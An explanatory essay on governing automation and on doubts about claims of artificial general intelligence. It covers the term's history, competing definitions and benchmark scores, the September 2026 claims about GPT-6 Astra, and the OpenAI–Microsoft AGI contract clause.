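# Governing Automation Before Artificial General Intelligence, and Why AGI Claims Are Doubted

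## Automation, artificial general intelligence and governance

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. The practice is old, but it now extends to work such as assessing benefit claims, driving taxis and drafting contracts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. People dispute what the term means and whether any system already fits it. Several large companies have made AGI their goal, and some of their leaders say that it is close or already here. Governance involves both subjects because anyone writing rules for the machines in use today has to decide how much weight to give claims about AGI.

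### Tasks, jobs and decisions

*Automation*, a chapter of design rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. "Formerly" is a little too narrow, because software may do work that people never did in the same way. For example, a bank's software may check every card payment for fraud. Staff never checked every payment, but people would have to do some version of this work without the software. The definition above therefore includes "or would otherwise do."

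Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In handling a claim for a state benefit, for example, software can fetch the claimant's earnings from tax records, work out whether they exceed the limit, choose to refuse the claim, and stop the payment. One agency might automate the first two steps and leave the choice to a clerk, while another automates all four. Both could truthfully say they had automated benefit claims, but only at the second does a machine decide whether somebody gets money. An automated decision, in the sense that matters for law, is a decision about a person that a machine makes wholly or largely by itself. It differs from other automated tasks, such as sorting parcels, because the person affected may want reasons,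 an appeal and a human being to hold responsible.

A job is a bundle of tasks, so automating some of them may not eliminate the job. The management scholar Ethan Mollick notes in passing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on computer work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They took tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the systems by the standard they apply to colleagues. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the group's standard for employees. Scoring 65% is far from doing 65% of a job, because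 someone still has to fix a report that has sound analysis but a wrong chart. Epoch is a single small research organisation, though, and we can infer little from its tasks about call centres or warehouses.

Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can add new coordination work. In its rules, the FAA warns of distraction, boredom and complacency in people whose main remaining duty is to watch a machine.

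### Agents and governance

Most of the systems behind the current debate are large language models. Developers train these programs to predict the next word in a text, which enables them to answer questions, write software and work through problems. A model connected to tools can become an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with software or other tools to reach a goal. If a customer wants a refund, a chatbot can draft a reply for an employee to send, while an agent can open the order record, compare it with the refund policy, send the money and write to the customer. The employee can correct an error in the chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent may have moved money by mistake before anybody reads about it.

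Governance here covers law, regulation, contracts, professional rules and company policy, all of which can apply to the same machine. For example, a hospital might buy software to rank emergency patients by urgency. Legislation gives patients a claim for negligence, a regulator decides whether the vendor may sell the product, and the purchase contract determines who pays for its errors. The medical profession's code keeps the doctor answerable for the patient, and hospital policy sets out when a nurse should overrule the ranking. The less formal rules govern much of the daily use of automation. Under the FAA rules, operating procedures and company policies should guide people in using automation, while the user keeps final responsibility for deciding whether to use it. A gap in legislation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that no rule applies, though a contract or internal policy usually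 gives little help to an outsider harmed by the machine.

### Where the term AGI came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines with something like human general intelligence, as Goertzel (2023) recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. That proved far harder than they expected, and the field turned to solving one kind of problem at a time, an approach researchers came to call narrow AI.

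Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons, but the term caught on only after it was proposed again as a book title. According to Ben Goertzel's August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection around 2002 on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and the researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but preferred it to alternatives such as "strong AI", which made everyone else's work sound weak and already had a separate meaning in the philosophy of mind. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) instead credits the term jointly to Goertzel,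 Legg and Peter Voss. Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out in 2005, and a conference series followed from 2006.

The people who gathered around the term were few and out of fashion. Goertzel told the journalist George Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines passed for "a nutcase", a remark that appears in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in September 2026. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the label as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal at a time when projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue were drawing the attention. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research then, heard it as a pejorative, since it implied that everybody else was busy with trivia. Both views appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish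 Line?*

Companies later adopted the term. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI whose aims included AGI, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). A few researchers had picked the term because it suited a book cover, and it became a business objective without anyone fixing its meaning.

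The working definition of AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. It does not specify which people, how many tasks, or how much of human work counts as cognitive, but it does distinguish generality from capability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a separate concept, though many speakers now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

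### Three senses of "hypothetical"

People call AGI hypothetical for three separate reasons, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The simplest objection to AGI claims is that nobody has built AGI. Some people dispute this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November 2026, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The Epoch results are evidence against any model yet meeting the broader working definition, though they come from only one employer.

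AGI claims are also doubted because there is no agreed way to recognise AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no empirical test is generally accepted. Proposed tests date back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and include the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A system could pass either and fail the other. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether agents can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Goertzel thinks the lack of a crisp definition need not be a practical problem, since biologists study viruses without an agreed definition of life. That seems right for research, but if a contract or statute refers to AGI, someone eventually has to decide whether a system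 qualifies.

The last reason is that claims about AGI's effects rest on inference, since nobody has observed them in a case that all sides accept. Gubrud's paper is an early example. It assumes that advanced AI could fully automate military production, and reasons that roughly equal rivals would then each feel pressure to start rearming first. It also expects wage labour to "evaporate" as an organising principle of the world economy. On what would replace it, Gubrud wrote, "We don't know." The reasoning may be sound, but its historical evidence came from other cases, chiefly the nuclear arms race. By contrast, appeals and accident reports provide direct evidence about benefit software and driverless taxis.

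The definition of AGI determines which of these doubts remain. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI has been in use since 2023, and its effects so far do not include the end of wage labour. Anyone who uses the term to imply consequences on the scale Gubrud described needs a more demanding definition, and then has to show that a machine meets it. It is easy to use the weaker definition to show that AGI has arrived, then assume consequences that depend on the more demanding one.

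### Arrival claims and imminence claims

An arrival claim is that an existing system is AGI, while an imminence claim is that AGI will exist within a stated or implied short time. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the arrival claim "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more guarded, saying in a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Musser described the company's position as AGI that "may have arrived or become imminent", which combines the two claims.

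Claims that AGI has arrived need different support from claims that it is imminent. For an arrival claim, a definition and a test of the existing system are enough, and outsiders with access to the system can check the result now. An imminence claim also needs a forecast, which can be checked against events only if its author named a quantity and a date. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made such a forecast about something much narrower than AGI. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best figure was then about five hours. By early March it was about twelve, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative.

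Doubts about whether a current system is AGI are not grounds for doubting forecasts of when AGI will arrive, or the reverse. AGI could be a year away even if Astra falls short of it, and a missed forecast date is no evidence about what a system released today can do.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Both kinds of claim rest on real abilities. The strongest models write and run software, do research mathematics and work for long stretches as agents. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. For software, METR uses the "50% time horizon", which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the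 time humans take to complete tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Cotra's twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was a 50% time horizon. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had few very long tasks. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Press coverage puts the newest models at about a human work week; *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes this figure from The Information. A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and the gains are weaker where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains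 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Two questions

How far to believe claims that AGI has arrived or is imminent is a separate question from what automation requires of institutions. Doubters and believers alike need to give a definition, a measure and, if they forecast, a date. Whoever is right, a person whose claim software has wrongly refused needs reasons and a way to appeal. Policy can still link the two questions, and some official strategies already refer to AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of the term is "simply impossible". A rule that takes effect when AGI arrives would therefore first need someone with the authority to choose a definition.

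## What would count as AGI

AGI has many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. In a 2025 essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, sorted the definitions into three groups, based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They find a serious fault in each group.

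### Impact, internal workings and behaviour

The best-known impact definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several of its terms are open to interpretation. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. Economically valuable work includes nursing and plumbing, so software without a body could qualify only if work done on computers made up more than half of the total. The plural "systems" might allow a collection of specialised machines to qualify together.

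Kapoor and Narayanan see the appeal of this definition, since a machine that met it would certainly matter. But they object that it describes the state of the world, so no laboratory test of a system alone could show whether the system meets it. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which they think we should not and will not do. The work to be measured also changes, because people shift to work that machines have not yet taken over. The objection is a little too strong if "outperform" means only that a system could do the work. Employers can try systems on samples of their own tasks, as Epoch AI did, and learn something before the technology spreads, though a few such trials cover far less than "most economically valuable work".

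Definitions based on internal workings depend on whether a system understands cause and effect, plans, or acquires skills as people do. Researchers can't easily observe any of this, so they test behaviour instead, and engineers then build systems that pass the tests without working that way internally. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to transform much of life before it resembles a human mind in every respect. That is a good reason for people interested in economic effects to set these definitions aside, but a weaker one for people who want to know whether a machine can learn as a person does.

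Behavioural definitions are the most common. They usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Once a benchmark defines success, developers have a reason to train for it, and a model may score higher on it without becoming more useful elsewhere. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures.

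### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with two scales, one for performance and one for generality. Performance runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, Superhuman, at which a system outperforms everyone. Between them, an Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person, a Competent one at least matches the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a Virtuoso one at least the 99th. A system can reach any of these levels on one kind of task, which makes it narrow, or across a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills, which makes it general. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was a narrow Virtuoso.

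Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals "Emerging AGI". The models were already Competent at short essays and simple code, but not at most tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "Competent AGI" matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it. The framework specifies more exactly than OpenAI's charter whom a machine has to beat, and it leaves out physical work, but it has no fixed list of tasks. Two examiners could agree on every percentile and still disagree about the level if one included more tasks that the model does badly.

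### A score out of one hundred

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of its mental abilities, and specifies tasks to test this. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow this classification. The paper adapts such tests for machines and weights ten abilities at 10% each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

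| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
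| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple mental tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

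Hendrycks and colleagues intend the tasks as a specification that anyone can check by hand, using whatever tests are best at the time. That makes the score harder to train for than a fixed benchmark. They note that the score leaves out touch and movement and does not directly predict automation or economic effects. An AI could score 100% without a tax accountant's specialist knowledge, and a system that did most paid office work could score below 100% because it misjudged musical rhythm.

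GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which means it could not retain new experience in the way the tests require. A person who learns a colleague's preferences on Monday can usually apply them on Thursday. The zero lowers GPT-5's total by at most ten points, because the total is the sum of the ability scores. The arithmetic mean across the ten abilities is 5.7 points.

The geometric mean of the same ten scores, which is the tenth root of their product, is zero because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. A single point there would raise the geometric mean to about 4.9, but would raise the arithmetic mean only from 5.7 to 5.8.

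The zero depends on how mental abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge them here and give GPT-5 the average of its two scores, which is 2, no zero remains and the geometric mean of the resulting nine abilities is about 5.4. Later versions of the theory separate the two, so Hendrycks and colleagues had a precedent for doing so. But the geometric mean should be interpreted carefully, because merging two categories can raise it from zero to more than half of the maximum.

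### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Averaging assumes that they can. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an AI could then appear general while failing entirely at something essential. People's abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable storage. Fourati therefore uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

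$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for one ability and $n$ is the number of abilities. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores reduce the result more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the lowest single score for very large negative values of $p$. Fourati's coherence measure averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1, which avoids choosing a single exponent. As $p$ falls, the result falls too unless all of a system's scores are equal.

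GPT-4 has a coherence score of 7% and GPT-5 has one of 24%. To keep zeros from disrupting the calculation, Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number, so the paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the exact value is zero. The 16% has little meaning, because a replacement number a thousand times smaller would halve it. The coherence score changes less, from 24% to about 22% when calculated from GPT-5's published row without any replacement.

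In support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things and the comparison covers very few models. Scores have also risen since then, with the winning entry in the benchmark's competition reaching 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% in 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

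Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a 2026 model, so the two measures can't yet be compared on newer systems. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, used the original figures. The 57% describes a system from 2025 and shouldn't be used to describe AI now.

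Better data would not settle which mean to use. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates two questions that an average conflates. The first is whether a point on one scale represents the same amount of improvement as a point on another, which giving every ability equal weight does not ensure. The second is whether a gain in one area may offset a failure in another, which depends on the purpose. It may in a rough index of progress, but a model's excellent arithmetic does not make up for a fabricated citation when a lawyer is using it. Fourati's argument from human psychology is of limited help with the second question, because a machine may be able to use other software to supply an ability it lacks.

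### Whether AI has a general factor

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. If AI systems showed a similar pattern, AGI would be easier to define, because good results on a few tests would be evidence about performance on many others.

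Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, at least in the older data. Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40–60% among people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with complete results on the five main benchmarks, the best single combination of scores captured 90% of the variation.

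That number is high partly because models improved at everything over time, which made all the scores rise together. Shared training data and developers' efforts to do well on known benchmarks have the same effect. When Krakauer removed the steady upward trend, the figure fell to 77%, still higher than the usual result for people.

Krakauer then compared periods, using four benchmarks. The general factor captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension emerged, separating deep search through a hard problem from breadth of recall. The result is interesting, but the later group contains only four models, too few to confirm a second factor, and the general factor still captured about 93% when all 22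 models were pooled. Some of the decline may also come from the benchmarks. As models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them are small and may be mostly noise, which weakens the correlations.

Even a strong general factor would not show that any of these systems is AGI, because it describes differences across a group. Ten weak models would produce a perfect general factor if each were slightly better than the last at every task. Tracking AGI through this pattern, as Krakauer proposes, is therefore different from checking whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter or measuring its AGI score.

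Reynolds adds a problem that testing more subjects cannot solve. If a model passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning, the reason could be general ability, but it could also be familiarity with the format, overlap with the training data, or the fact that all the tasks were short. All of these explanations fit the results so far, but they predict different results on the next unfamiliar job. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the suspected condition, for instance by making the tasks longer. Tests designed for humans need particular care. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which language models' scores on psychological questionnaires failed to predict how the models ranked on matched tasks, and for sexism and racism the order was reversed.

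### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

Greg Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether its GPT-6 Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The answer depends heavily on which definition they use. Aguilera Briones used five kinds of definition to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only when performance on tasks was enough. It failed when the standard was a graded scale of capabilities, a psychological profile or efficient learning, and it could not be judged by the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

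The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the verdicts are provisional. The procedure is still useful because it requires the judge to state which people, tasks and conditions a definition assumes, who wrote it, who may revise it and who profits from the answer.

The organisation ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can solve every game-like environment in its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, which were achieved with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.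 With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at every setting from medium to maximum, and its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. That fairly explains the gap between the two scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of the advance, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The harness may even make the comparison with people fairer, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The 62.7% score is the better measure of the model by itself, while 99.9% is suitable for describing the whole system if the harness is named.

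Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is direct evidence of efficiency within a game. Counting moves doesn't measure efficiency over a lifetime, because it leaves out how much the system had to read in training. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who revived the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading, without needing the whole internet. Astra's success with the adapter also doesn't show that it has the lasting memory GPT-5 lacked. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accepts the claim that AGI has arrived but notes that what Astra learns disappears when the run ends.

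Outside ARC-AGI-3, the results are uneven. The AGI Society lists Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its scores were lower on benchmarks that require operating software: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable, and 41.4% isn't necessarily worse than a typical person would do. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the mathematics score that Astra could do nearly everything on a computer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a milder version of this unevenness, with Astra leading Epoch AI's overall index but trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

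There is even less evidence for judging Astra by older proposals. The AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something its designers can't account for. OpenAI's own economic definition also remains untested. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks. Astra therefore has a strong case under one part of the learning definition, but no established verdict under the charter or the AGI score.

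### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims for language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out ten tasks in a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. Two are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about plot and motive. Two more are to write biographies and legal briefs without making anything up. Others are to learn almost any new video game within hours, to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to produce books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help. According to the AGI Society's summary of the terms, success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the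 "G" in AGI.

The list has an advantage over a single benchmark, since training for legal briefs is unlikely to help much with video games. But the threshold of eight tasks is higher than it looks. Only seven of the tasks can be done without prize-winning work, so a system would need at least one achievement of that quality to pass, and very few well-educated adults could meet the same standard.

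Some evidence favours Astra. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, and OpenAI reports that Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, though the task in the bet covers arbitrary proofs. The discovery does not count towards Astra, because a stronger internal model produced it. The AGI Society makes the general point that one system may not be able to do everything that several systems can do between them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance, judging by early reports, and welcomed the way it builds explicit models of its surroundings. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

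### Moving goalposts and poor proxies

Forrester accuses Marcus and other independent critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus and 32 co-authors defined AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, yet he answered the claims about Astra with the much harder list from the bet. Forrester is right about the list's difficulty, as the arithmetic of the threshold shows. The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage published the list at the end of 2024, well before Astra and before the adult-based definition. Marcus has endorsed two standards that differ greatly in difficulty, and he ought to say which one he means by "AGI".

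Moving the goalposts usually means accepting a criterion and then withdrawing it once a machine has met it. The field has a reputation for this. According to Musser, researchers redrew the boundary between machine and human after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots arrived. Some of this was surely defensive, but some of it came from learning what the tests measured. People had thought chess needed broad intelligence because the people who play it well have other abilities too. Then a program played it superbly and could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test of generality.

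ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice but kept the same definition of AGI. Replacing the tests fits its stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI, even if it might look like evasion, and the organisation expects its tests to advance as AI does. However, it accepts that passing an ARC test can never confirm AGI. Without a final test, supporters of the definition can say indefinitely that AGI has not been reached.

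Criteria for AGI can also be loosened. To its credit, Forrester wrote its criteria down in August 2025, defining AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains. The first of its four stages, "competent AGI", covers systems that work on connected tasks for days, notice gaps in their own knowledge and refine their actions, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester says Astra meets that stage, and the headline announces that AGI has arrived. But a system could reach that stage without the autonomy and breadth in Forrester's definition.

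Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig make a more principled argument for an early date. They count the language models of 2023 as AGI on the basis of breadth alone. Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine which masters it gains a much wider capacity. Some people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but in the models language and reasoning are not cleanly separate. The range of possible requests to the models is also open-ended.

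This position is consistent, and *Levels of AGI* partly supports it by calling the same models "Emerging AGI". It also fits the older contrast between AGI and narrow AI. But it omits proficiency, which most of the other definitions include, and GPT-4, from the same year, scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Ben Goertzel's reply about Astra has the opposite problem. He told Musser that the model lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. But a model that could do whatever an accomplished researcher can, and faster, would satisfy most definitions of human-level AI.

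Both sides can guard against the charge by naming a criterion before the result is known, as Marcus and Brundage did, and Forrester too. The AGI Society observed that neither Jensen Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, test or threshold when they made their statements about Astra.

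## Who declares AGI, and what they stand to gain

At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman acknowledged that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", but suggested that in a couple of years people would date its creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

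Reports differed on what Brockman claimed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays the Washington Post's report that he told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI, whereas Axios reported that he claimed AGI for OpenAI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The press also had to supply the definition of AGI. Constantin cited OpenAI's definition of systems "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the economic definition from the company's charter. OpenAI has published both, and a model could meet the first without meeting the second.

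Brockman said he singled out Astra for its ability to operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. This ability is somewhat relevant to the charter's definition, since much paid work consists of such tasks. A GDPval score would have been more relevant, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out.

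Jensen Huang followed on Sunday 6 September with a post congratulating OpenAI. He wrote that "AGI has arrived", that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that 400,000 more would soon come online. This was his second declaration of the year. In March, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call on 26 August, he had dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

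These statements are hard to reconcile, because AGI could not have arrived with Astra if it had already arrived by March. They could be consistent if Huang used a different definition each time, but the September post, like Brockman's remarks, contained neither a definition nor a test.

### The AGI clause

The contract Brockman mentioned was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which for years gave both companies a financial stake in whether AGI existed. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it would regain control of its most valuable technology,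 while Microsoft stood to gain from denying that any system qualified. The only public definition was the charter's, and the two companies could have argued for years over what counted as "most economically valuable work".

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more measurable definition of AGI the year before. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totalled about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could end the licence only when its technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full. The definition had little to do with intelligence, because it would have excluded a scientific breakthrough with no market and might have included a hugely profitable narrow product.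 The companies could also have disputed whether a system met it, because they would have had to estimate the profits before they came in.

Under the next version, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and the exclusive right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to offer OpenAI's API, the interface that lets customers' software use its models. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would expire in 2030 anyway. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, until 2032.

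A declaration would thus have gained OpenAI nothing from Microsoft unless the panel verified it, which would have stopped the payments. Microsoft still had reason to want the panel to reject a declaration, but less than before, because it would keep the products either way and owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. For every dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of income but gained, as a part-owner, a claim on about 27 cents of the savings.

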